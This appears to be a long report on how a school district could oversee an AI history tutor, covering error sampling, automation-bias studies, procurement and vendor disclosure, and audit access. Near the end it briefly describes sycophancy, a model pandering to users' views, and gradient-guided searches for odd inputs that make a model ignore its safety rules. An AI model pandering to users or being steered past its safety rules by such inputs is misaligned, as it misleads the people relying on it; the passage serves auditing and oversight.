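If a sample of 300 outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher than that, a sample of this size would contain no errors less than one time in 20. The rule of three gives the upper limit for other sample sizes as roughly 3 divided by *n*, where *n* is the number of outputs checked without finding an error.

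If each of the district's 5,000 pupils receives 20 messages a week, the tutor sends 100,000 messages, and an error rate of one per cent would make 1,000 of them wrong. The team can't rule out that many errors from its sample, though there may be none. To bring the limit down to ten wrong messages a week, the team would have to read 30,000 messages without finding an error, which would take 250 hours at half a minute each.

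Random sampling is much better at detecting common errors. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. About 7 per cent of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained errors, from small technical slips to misleading explanations, even though the lecturers had supplied the correct answers. At that rate, a random sample of 300 messages would include about 21 with errors, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a billion. GPT-4 is an old model and the district's tutor teaches history, so the figure does not predict how that tutor would perform. But it shows that someone could detect a very bad product by reading its messages for an afternoon.

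The calculation also assumes that the teachers recognise every error they read. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 2 per cent, or 2,000 messages a week. They would learn less from reading 15 whole conversations of 20 messages each, because errors tend to cluster within a conversation. The result applies only to the version of the tutor that wrote the messages.

### Errors that gather in rare topics

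A low overall error rate can hide a very high one on a particular subject. Suppose that 50 of the week's 100,000 messages concern the town's history, and 40 of those are false. These errors add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate, but pupils who ask about this history get a false answer four times out of five.

A random sample of 300 messages has about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one of the 40. A team that drew a new sample every week would take about nine weeks on average to find one, and by then the class would have finished the topic. Language models are prone to this pattern because they do worst where training data are scarce. The pattern is stronger in schools because a whole class asks about the same subject in the same week.

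Staff can target their checks where errors are likely. The team could search the logs for the name of the town and read all 50 messages in under half an hour. Before the lesson, the history teacher could try her own task on the tutor several times in different words, including the leading question a pupil might ask about why the strikers burned the mill. Pupils could have a button for reporting answers that look wrong, but a thirteen-year-old who has never heard of the boiler has no reason to press it.

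Targeted checks find far more errors per hour of reading than random samples do, but they don't give an estimate of the overall error rate. If 40 of 50 answers about the town were false, the district still wouldn't know how often the tutor gets fractions wrong. Targeted checks also depend on someone guessing where the tutor is weak, and a random sample offers some protection if the guess is wrong. A district with ten hours of staff time a week would do well to spend most of it on targeted checks, since a modest random sample is enough to show whether errors are common.

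### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

All these checks rely on a person noticing an error when she sees it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this less likely. The clearest estimate of its effect in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard score for how suspicious it looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

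| Radiologists' experience | Scored correctly when the suggestion was right | Scored correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scores right after a wrong suggestion. The product was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages do not apply to a working clinic. But the run of correct answers at the start is realistic. A teacher whose AI tutor handles fractions well all September has the same reason to relax.

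Language models write fluent explanations, which might make their errors harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The evidence is stronger that doctors miss a language model's errors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

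Doctors offered ChatGPT recommendations with errors planted in some cases scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who never saw the errors.

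The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment, with 223 health professionals, which suggests that flawed advice is worse. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. The review also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A teacher would therefore be most likely to accept the tutor's answers on subjects for which she has no textbook to hand, such as a fire in 1871.

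Teachers show a similar weakness, at least when checking grades. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes a randomised experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that an AI had given the grade, and others that another teacher had. When the grade was too harsh, the AI label made what the article calls the grading fairness gap 22 per cent larger. Because that figure is relative, we cannot tell from it how many unfair grades the teachers let through. EducationHQ reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A school might therefore be choosing the wrong people if it has its most enthusiastic users check the tutor.

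#### Evidence against a simple story

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in two experiments on public sector decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of whether the prediction came from a human expert or an algorithm.

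In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers similarly trusted and followed a mock crime-prediction system's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. If the history teacher had grown up hearing that the strikers burned the mill, she might have approved the tutor's answer because it matched what she had heard, however the tutor explained it.

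These results conflict less with the medical trials than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, while the trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors' work suffers when a machine is wrong. People who trust both sources equally can still pass on a machine's errors. The trial's finding is the one that matters to a pupil who reads the false answer. The grading experiment did find that the label mattered, but only its result for harsh grades is relevant here, so the evidence that people defer more to machines is mixed.

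People may also be more careful in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a working clinical setting had copied a chatbot called PreA. A classifier barely beat chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. These results suggest that the doctors did not copy PreA wholesale, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the results can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

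None of these studies involved someone monitoring a live conversation between an AI system and a child. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models uses written cases or structured tasks, which give the doctor time to think. A teacher supervising thirty screens has less time and would probably do worse.

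### Green's case against relying on oversight

If reviewers miss so much, a rule that requires a reviewer may do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Others require that a person keep the discretion to disagree with the computer. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands the system and can overrule it, but none defines the term.

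Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. When people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, have regularly detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Green also points to an old problem with automation, where an institution buys a system because it outperforms the staff and then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes.

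His more original claim is that requiring a human to check the output lets an agency present a doubtful system as safe, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the human when the system fails. After Detroit's police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed, yet by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, although police leaders had chosen the technology.

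The officers in Detroit investigated badly, as Green accepts. But when a system is wrong 96 per cent of the time, a careless officer will sooner or later act on one of its errors, and its buyers should expect that.

Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before adopting it, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Under this proposal, the district's superintendent would have had to show that teachers could catch the tutor's errors. That would have been hard, because teachers don't see its messages until pupils have read them.

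Parts of the argument fit schools less well. Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores, where the reviewer is judging a forecast that nobody can check yet, whereas the history teacher can look up who burned the mill. The district also bought the tutor because she can't sit beside every pupil, not because the tutor knows more history than she does. The claim that oversight policies encourage agencies to adopt bad systems also rests on examples. Green does not show how many agencies would have refused a system if they couldn't have promised a human check.

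His argument about blame is stronger. A teacher who could catch most errors would still be answering for a product that others chose, and the more errors she caught, the easier it would be for the district to keep a poor product.

### Oversight that someone has tested and paid for

Defenders of oversight can reply that in most of these failures, the institution gave people a duty but no help in carrying it out. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also thinks better design could improve oversight to some extent, for instance by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's.

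*When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) shows how much the design can matter. In the study, 24 teachers used AI to make pictures for maths lessons, which had to show the correct number of objects. When the teachers could intervene only during generation, 70 of 117 pictures (about 60 per cent) had the correct number. When they could correct the picture afterwards, 91 of 93 did (about 98 per cent). The version with later control also left more of the work to the teacher, so checking alone may not explain the whole difference. The conditions were also nearly ideal, since anyone can count the objects and the teacher could fix a wrong number immediately.

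Diagnosis is much harder to check, but a warning can help reviewers do better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

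The improvement is real, but its size is uncertain, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The lights also came from the combined ratings of three other language models, which a school using this method couldn't inspect either. If all three had learned the same false story about the mill, the light would have been green.

The best example of well-resourced oversight comes from AI tutoring, the setting where the history teacher is weakest. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 165 pupils in UK secondary schools received help from either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took ultimate responsibility for its every interaction with pupils. They approved over 76 per cent of its messages unchanged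 or after editing only a character or two, such as removing an emoji. Pupils helped by the supervised LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem correctly than those helped by a human tutor.

This shows that people can review a live AI tutor's messages and that pupils can learn well from the result, but not how much the review contributed, because no group used LearnLM without supervision. A high approval rate could mean that the messages were good or that the human tutors had begun approving them without proper checks. Planting errors in some messages would have shown whether the tutors were still checking.

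Most schools could not afford the same arrangement. At half a minute a message, reading the district's 100,000 messages a week would take about 833 hours, or 24 full-time reviewers working 35 hours each. They would have to be on duty whenever pupils were typing and know every subject the pupils asked about. A district might still find this cheaper than human tutoring, but it would have to hire reviewers because teachers could not do the work between lessons.

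In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) suggest moving much of the oversight effort to before and after the system runs. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as handling a researcher's correspondence at dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and human attention drifts over time. So the person in charge sets rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspects its records afterwards and revises the rules. She must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

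A tutor is simpler than such an agent, but the same approach would suit it. The district could instruct the tutor to answer questions about the town only from documents that the history department has approved, and to refer any other questions about the town to a teacher. Each week, staff would read the referred questions and a sample of the logs, and tighten the rules when they found a new weakness. The tutor might not always follow its instructions, so someone would have to test whether it does. The superintendent would be accountable for the rules, since he has the power to set them, and the teacher for the questions that reached her. The vendor would have to let the district write the rules and read the logs.

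## What institutions learn and control when they buy AI

Once a school district has signed a contract that doesn't let it write an AI tutor's rules or read its logs, the vendor has little reason to grant either. The time to ask is during procurement, the process by which an institution chooses, contracts for and pays for a product. Few public bodies can shape the AI they use in any other way. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities who worked on buying or overseeing technology. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves. They bought AI under the same rules they used to buy pencils and school buses.

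### From the first request to the renewal

A full purchase would take the district through six steps. At each step, it could learn something or secure a right, but it could easily fail to do so.

| Step | What the district could learn or secure | How it loses the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | What the tutor is for, and how many errors would count as failure | It asks for "an AI tutor" and sets no measure of success |
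| Inviting bids | Test results, weak subjects, the name of the underlying model | It reuses its questions for ordinary software |
| Comparing vendors | How each tutor answers the district's own questions | It watches a demonstration that the vendor prepared |
| Signing the contract | Access to logs, notice of changes, a duty to investigate errors | It accepts the vendor's standard terms |
| Using the product | Errors that appear only with real pupils | It has no right to the logs, or nobody to read them |
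| Renewing | Whether the tutor did what the district bought it for | Staff have come to depend on it, and nobody kept a record |

Cities often invite bids through a request for proposals, a document that sets out the buyer's needs and asks vendors to explain how they would meet them. In an earlier technology purchase that one procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten employees scored every bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. A vendor could do well on these criteria and in the demonstration even if its AI tutor invents local history.

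The usual criteria for buying software suit older products better than AI. City staff checked that software was secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems. They did not normally ask whether its answers were right, because buyers assume that ordinary software does what its programmers specified. Vendors often did not volunteer basic facts. In one city, staff who bought an AI chatbot service never discussed with the vendor the risk that it would give wrong information.

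Institutions also have to agree to contracts too early. Cities had to negotiate and sign before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms only after problems appeared. One city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract included five support calls. A short paid trial, with access to the logs and no commitment to continue, would let a district learn something about the system before it signs.

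One specialist described negotiating over indemnity, a vendor's promise to cover the city's costs if, for example, someone sues over biased results. Indemnity is worth having, but it protects only the budget. The superintendent could have the vendor pay for a lawsuit about the mill fire and still be unable to tell the parents how many children had read the story.

### Policy choices inside the product

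A buyer who skips these questions gives up some control over policy as well as information. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that a government agency that buys a machine-learning system adopts policies made by its designers. Designers have to decide what the system should optimise, what it should predict, what kind of model to use, which data to train it on, and how staff will work with it. Some of these decisions settle questions that officials used to settle, such as whether it is worse to accuse an innocent person or to miss a guilty one.

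Purchasing rules don't require anyone to examine those decisions. They are meant to secure a good price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. A US federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons when it writes a new rule, but contracts are exempt. An agency can therefore change how it treats people by buying a product, without the expert scrutiny or public debate that a rule making the same change would need.

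Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. A man named Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of it in sentencing, partly because of how it might take account of gender. The state said the program compared each offender with a group of the same gender. But no court, including the state's supreme court, could establish how the program used gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had ever deliberated about it. In 2017 the US Solicitor General advised the federal Supreme Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined it. If that argument persuaded the justices, COMPAS avoided their review partly because the state didn't know how the program it had bought worked.

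The tutor also follows policies that somebody chose, such as whether to give a stuck pupil the answer or a hint, and how sure to sound when it has little information. Under the Department for Education's public product safety standards in England, AI products for learners should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Teachers can argue with that policy, and a later minister can change it. In the district, whoever wrote the system prompt decided the same question, and the school board may not know that a decision was made.

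Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat AI purchases as policymaking, with expert advice, stated reasons and public involvement. Since most agencies lack the expertise, they propose central teams shared by many agencies, modelled on two federal technology teams from the Obama years. They also favour "contestable design", which shows staff the settings that involve value judgements and lets them revisit those settings while the system is in use.

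A district could not practically do all this for every piece of software. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that Mulligan and Bamberger accept this and do not ask for it in every technology purchase. A program that books meeting rooms can go through the ordinary process, while a tutor that explains the town's history to thirteen-year-olds is a better candidate for public discussion. But a school board can debate how confident the tutor should sound only if the vendor first discloses the instructions it has given the tutor.

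### What buyers find out when they ask

In 2018, Brauneis and Goodman reported in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* on public records requests they had sent to 42 agencies in 23 US states about six algorithmic programs. According to Mulligan and Bamberger's summary, only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithms and substantial detail about how it had developed them. Most of the agencies did not hold that information themselves, and most had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Trade secrecy may explain the missing algorithms, but the agencies could have written down their goals without any help from a vendor.

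Those programs made predictions and predate today's chatbots. By the time Johnson and colleagues did their interviews, between December 2023 and June 2024, some cities had begun to ask harder questions. Vendors often refused to say whether the training data included copyrighted material, whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups, and they often cited intellectual property as the reason.

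Vendors' answers did not always help. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. After another city bought a gunshot detection system, the vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so the staff created their own measures.

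The most useful disclosure in the study was much simpler. A vendor of self-flying drones told a city which environments its technology was inaccurate in, and the city wrote a policy that kept the drones out of them, without anyone needing to understand the model. A warning that the tutor was unreliable on local history would have been just as easy to act on.

Johnson and colleagues found their cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more staff to ask questions than a typical local government. They interviewed no vendors, so the accounts of refusals come only from the cities.

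Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies for *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a study of the AI FactSheet. The FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions about an AI product. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and has grown to more than 600 public organisations. Vendors fill in the form when they want to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition keeps the completed forms in a public, searchable register.

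Two of the researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3, using criteria from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 FactSheets got the top score on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, meaning they gave little or no relevant information, and 10 got the middle score. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

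Vendors reported performance just as poorly. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90 per cent accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products or repeat a test. One vendor answered the question about performance with the time that users saved writing reports, which does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

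If the tutor's vendor had filled in a typical FactSheet, the superintendent would have learned that the product helps secondary pupils with homework, but not how often it is wrong. He could not have fully relied on even a good FactSheet, because the coalition mainly checks that vendors have answered the questions and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are true. The 39 products also come from vendors that chose to deal with the coalition, and those that did not may well disclose less.

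### Why vendors disclose so little

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues some reasonable explanations for limiting what they disclose. Competitors can use public records law to obtain what a company writes to a government agency, and anyone can read the register. The details a careful buyer would want, such as how a company writes its prompts or tunes its model, are often the main difference between its product and a rival's. Small companies without lawyers were especially cautious.

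The register also serves as advertising for vendors. Several saw the FactSheet as a chance to stand out, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in one city government, for example, didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

Many vendors, including the tutor's, also rent their model and cannot describe its training data. They would have to ask the developer for the information the buyer wants, often with little more bargaining power than the buyer has.

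The best account of these chains is Sharma and Molamohammadi's (2026) *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, which reviews research and regulation on the AI tools that employers use to screen job applicants. An employer may combine one company's program for extracting information from CVs, another company's program for ranking candidates, and its own cut-off score. Each part can pass its own test even if the combination discriminates. For example, a program that accurately records career breaks does no harm by itself. But if the ranking program deducts points for those breaks, and the employer sets its cut-off just above the scores that mothers returning to work tend to get, the combination will tend to reject those mothers.

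US employment law generally holds employers responsible for hiring outcomes, but employers can't inspect their vendors' programs. Vendors can inspect their own programs but rarely see how they perform on a particular employer's applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that even if everybody cooperated, no single party would see enough to audit the whole system.

Sharma and Molamohammadi's conclusion goes too far. If everyone involved cooperated, someone could send test applications through the assembled system and count who was rejected, and the two recommend audits of the integrated system. Their conclusion is more convincing about causes, since a count of rejections would not show which company's component was responsible.

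Dependence on a developer explains many of the vendors' poor answers about training data, but not the 21 FactSheets without performance results. The tutor's vendor cannot list the documents that the developer used to train the model, but it can test the finished tutor on a thousand history questions and publish the score. It also knows which company's model it pays for. Competition is a likelier reason for the missing results. A vendor that admits to a 7 per cent error rate looks worse than a rival that reports nothing, even if the rival's product is wrong twice as often. A buyer can remove that disadvantage by requiring the same test from every bidder and rejecting bids that leave it out.

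Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the FactSheet to start a conversation with a vendor, and assess the system through pilots, tests and independent audits. A privacy specialist told them about a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Their approach is sensible for a form that vendors fill in voluntarily, but it requires staff who have time for the conversation and know what to ask next. A friendly understanding between a vendor and a purchasing officer also leaves parents without anything they can read.

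### AI that arrives without a purchase

All of this assumes that the district runs a full purchasing process. Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews that cities acquire most AI in other ways. They did not count purchases, so "most" is an impression, but the routes they describe are common.

AI tools can be risky even when they cost little or nothing, but cities let employees buy cheap things with a government payment card on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. One city's pilot of a generative AI tool cost five dollars, and many chat programs are free. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have given its maker residents' information and confidential government business. Companies and universities also donate AI systems. A city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract with a vendor, which saves time but often means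 accepting terms it didn't negotiate.

Cities differ in how much they know about the technology their departments acquire. One city centrally reviewed everything that involved an outside company, including gifts. In another, departments such as the police and the public schools had long been free to buy technology without consulting the IT department, and an IT director there said that his office saw little of the purchases below the spending limit. A school superintendent in such a city could not list the AI tools that teachers use, and so could not answer for them.

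Institutions also acquire AI through products they already have. Vendors added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and some refused to let cities switch the features off or keep their data out of model training. One city stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker. It could do this because it had other ways to hold meetings, but staff in several cities struggled to disable AI features in office software that everybody needed for daily work.

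Schools are especially exposed to this. For *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), EdReports, which reviews curriculum materials, examined ten companies that sell such materials and learning software to US schools, including four of the largest publishers. Using only information the companies had made public, it found that they mostly add AI to established products. A district may have chosen a maths programme years ago after a careful review, and the programme may since have gained a chat assistant that the reviewers did not see.

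Companies often cited research on the original product, sometimes on the same page that advertised its AI feature, although much of that research was older than the feature. Only one of the ten companies cited an outside evaluation of how its AI tool affected students' results. All ten said that AI supports teachers and does not replace them, but EdReports could not tell whether every product had a built-in step for a teacher to check the output.

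It was also hard to tell whose model a product used. Product pages tended to imply that the AI was the company's own, but a privacy policy or technical document sometimes showed that the model was licensed. No maker of tutoring and writing tools in the scan clearly named the underlying model on its website. Families often get such tools themselves, so a pupil may be using one that no school has reviewed.

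A company that leaves something off its website might still tell a customer who asked, and ten companies are a small part of the market. EdReports also has an interest in concluding that districts need independent reviews. But EdReports is right that little independent information exists on whether these tools teach well. Common Sense Media had rated the learning potential of more than 2,800 education products, but it paused those reviews in January 2026 to focus on the risks of AI.

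### What different remedies oblige a vendor to hand over

Reformers have tried several ways to strengthen the buyer's position. They differ in what the vendor is asked to do and, more importantly for a district, in what happens when the vendor refuses.

| Remedy | What the vendor should provide | What the buyer can do if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | A stated purpose, evidence for its claims, its policies on AI safety, a complaints route | Choose another product |
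| GovAI FactSheet | Written answers about data, testing and intended use | Ask again, or choose another product |
| GovAI contract clauses | A plan for incidents, repair of faults, a means of monitoring and auditing the system | Enforce the contract |
| Compulsory internal review | Whatever the institution's own policy demands | Block the purchase |

England's standards have the widest reach because the Department for Education addresses them to every supplier, so no school has to negotiate them alone. The Department first published them in January 2025 and extended them a year later. Some apply directly to the mill fire case. Suppliers should back up their claims about a product, test new versions before release and keep a log of prompts and responses. Products should not mislead users or convey "unjustified confidence", a phrase that fits the tutor's answer about the strikers.

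They would still have left the history teacher without most of what she needed. The Department does not ask suppliers to disclose training data. It expects them to announce changes to a product's purpose, which would not cover a new model that does the same job differently. Supervisors should get alerts and reports about harmful content, but a calm paragraph about a fire in 1871 would not trigger an alert, and the section on monitoring gives schools no express right to read ordinary conversations. The complaints route is for safety issues, and a supplier could argue that a historical error isn't one.

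It is also not entirely clear how binding the standards are. Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, a written parliamentary answer, described them as safeguards that developers "must meet", but the document is guidance and mostly sets out what products "should" do. Some of it refers to existing law, such as data protection, but a school that wanted to hold a supplier to the rest would be wise to copy it into the contract. Even then, the school might have trouble proving a breach, because the Department expects "sufficient" testing without giving a number. The Department is working with Oxford's education department on examples of what the standards mean in practice, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined products and conversations for this work.

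The GovAI Coalition's contract clauses are stronger where a vendor signs them. Most of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study planned to pick the clauses that mattered most to them. But vendors often refused to change their terms, and the clauses don't help when a city uses a free tool or a borrowed contract. Scholars have also largely overlooked whether AI contracts deliver what people expect of them, as Giulia Cusenza observes in the announcement of her study of US state contracts (Law and Technology Workshop, 2025).

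Rules from central government can help, but they may not last. The Biden administration issued a memorandum setting governance requirements for federal agencies' use of AI, and the Trump administration later revoked it. The memorandum never covered school districts, which could at most have hoped that vendors would offer everyone the terms they had to offer federal agencies.

Internal reviews with the power to block a purchase have the best record in the interviews, though the evidence comes from very few cases. One city required a review before any AI purchase. When a vendor told Rebecca, the official in charge, that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she turned the product down. The policy did not force the vendor to reveal the information, but the vendor lost the sale by withholding it. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead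 even though vendors had not met the city's standards.

#### What a small district could enforce

A district with 5,000 pupils can copy Rebecca's policy, because it doesn't need a lawyer or a data scientist to say no. Once it has bought something, it is in a weaker position, because the vendor can afford to lose it as a customer and nobody on its staff can judge whether a statement about training data is true. In Johnson and colleagues' study, employees of the smaller cities were also less likely to know about the templates and networks that might have helped them.

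Such a district should therefore prefer contract terms whose breach an ordinary administrator would notice. The district will never know whether the vendor has kept a promise to use "diverse and representative data", but it will notice if the vendor misses a deadline of five working days to hand over the conversation logs on a given subject. It would also notice if the vendor broke a promise to name the underlying model, to give a month's notice before replacing it, or to let the district switch off a new AI feature without losing the rest of the product. Notice of a new model would be especially useful, because staff could repeat their test questions before pupils used the new version.

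The vendor may refuse to negotiate any of this with a small district. Piggybacking could help here. If a state or a group of large districts negotiated a contract that included these duties, small districts could join on the same terms, and the vendor would risk much more by breaking them. The lead negotiator would have to get the terms right, since the districts that joined later would probably not reopen them.

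The district also has to be able to stop using the tutor, because a vendor that knows the district can manage without its product has a reason to keep answering the district's calls. The district could sign for one school year at a time and show the school board its test results before each renewal. It should also keep lesson materials in a form that works without the tutor.

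## Testing and auditing a system from outside

A school board reviewing test results before it renews an AI tutor should ask who ran the tests and what they could see. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The maker, the buyer or an independent third party can conduct one, but their access to the system differs.

| Auditor | What it can usually see | What weakens the result |
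|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whatever it built, including its documents, data and logs | It chooses what to test and which results to publish |
| Buyer | The product's outputs, and its own records of what happened to pupils or patients | It may lack the time, the skill or the contractual right to look further |
| Independent third party | Whatever the maker, the buyer or a law lets it see | It may depend on the company it is auditing for access and fees |

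*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) found that developers mostly evaluated their own systems and chose what to disclose. Some companies had let outsiders test leading models, but as far as the public knew, those outsiders could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. A vendor that rents its model from another company has to test it from outside, much as the district does.

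### What outputs alone can answer

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights and the calculations behind each answer, and tune it. Outside-the-box access covers the company's documents, code, training data and internal test results, which show how it built and deployed the system.

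| Question about the tutor | Access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does it get the district's history questions wrong? | Black-box |
| Does it treat two pupils differently when only their background differs? | Black-box, for the cases tried |
| Can some odd wording make it ignore its safety rules? | Black-box may find one by luck; white-box searches far more efficiently |
| Does the model still hold harmful knowledge that its makers trained it to withhold? | White-box, by tuning it |
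| Do the training data contain a false account of the mill fire? | Outside-the-box |
| Did the company already know about this weakness? | Outside-the-box |

An auditor can prove that a system has a fault by finding one wrong answer, but she cannot prove that it has none, because she can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor could compare a model's answers to conservatives and liberals thousands of times, find no difference, and still miss one that another question would have revealed. With white-box access, she could check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish the two groups at all. If they do not, she has much stronger evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to their politics. Methods for inspecting these calculations are imperfect and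 still in development.

White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. An auditor can use gradients to guide the search towards inputs that make the model fail, some of which look like gibberish. A teacher wouldn't think to type them, but a pupil might copy one from the internet.

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor, objected that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems they could fix. She also rejected the claim that black-box auditors must rely on invented inputs, because her own company uses all the historical data it can get, which show how a system treated real people.

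She is largely right about a district deciding whether to renew the tutor. The district needs to know whether the tutor is often wrong, and the vendor can look for the reason. But historical data cannot help evaluate a product that nobody has used yet, or reveal a failure that has not happened. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor can use this access with any kind of model to look for failures before they happen.

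Companies worry that auditors with fuller access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could run analyses on the company's computers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A regulator could send inspectors to an AI developer, though no school district will.

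### A test the district could run

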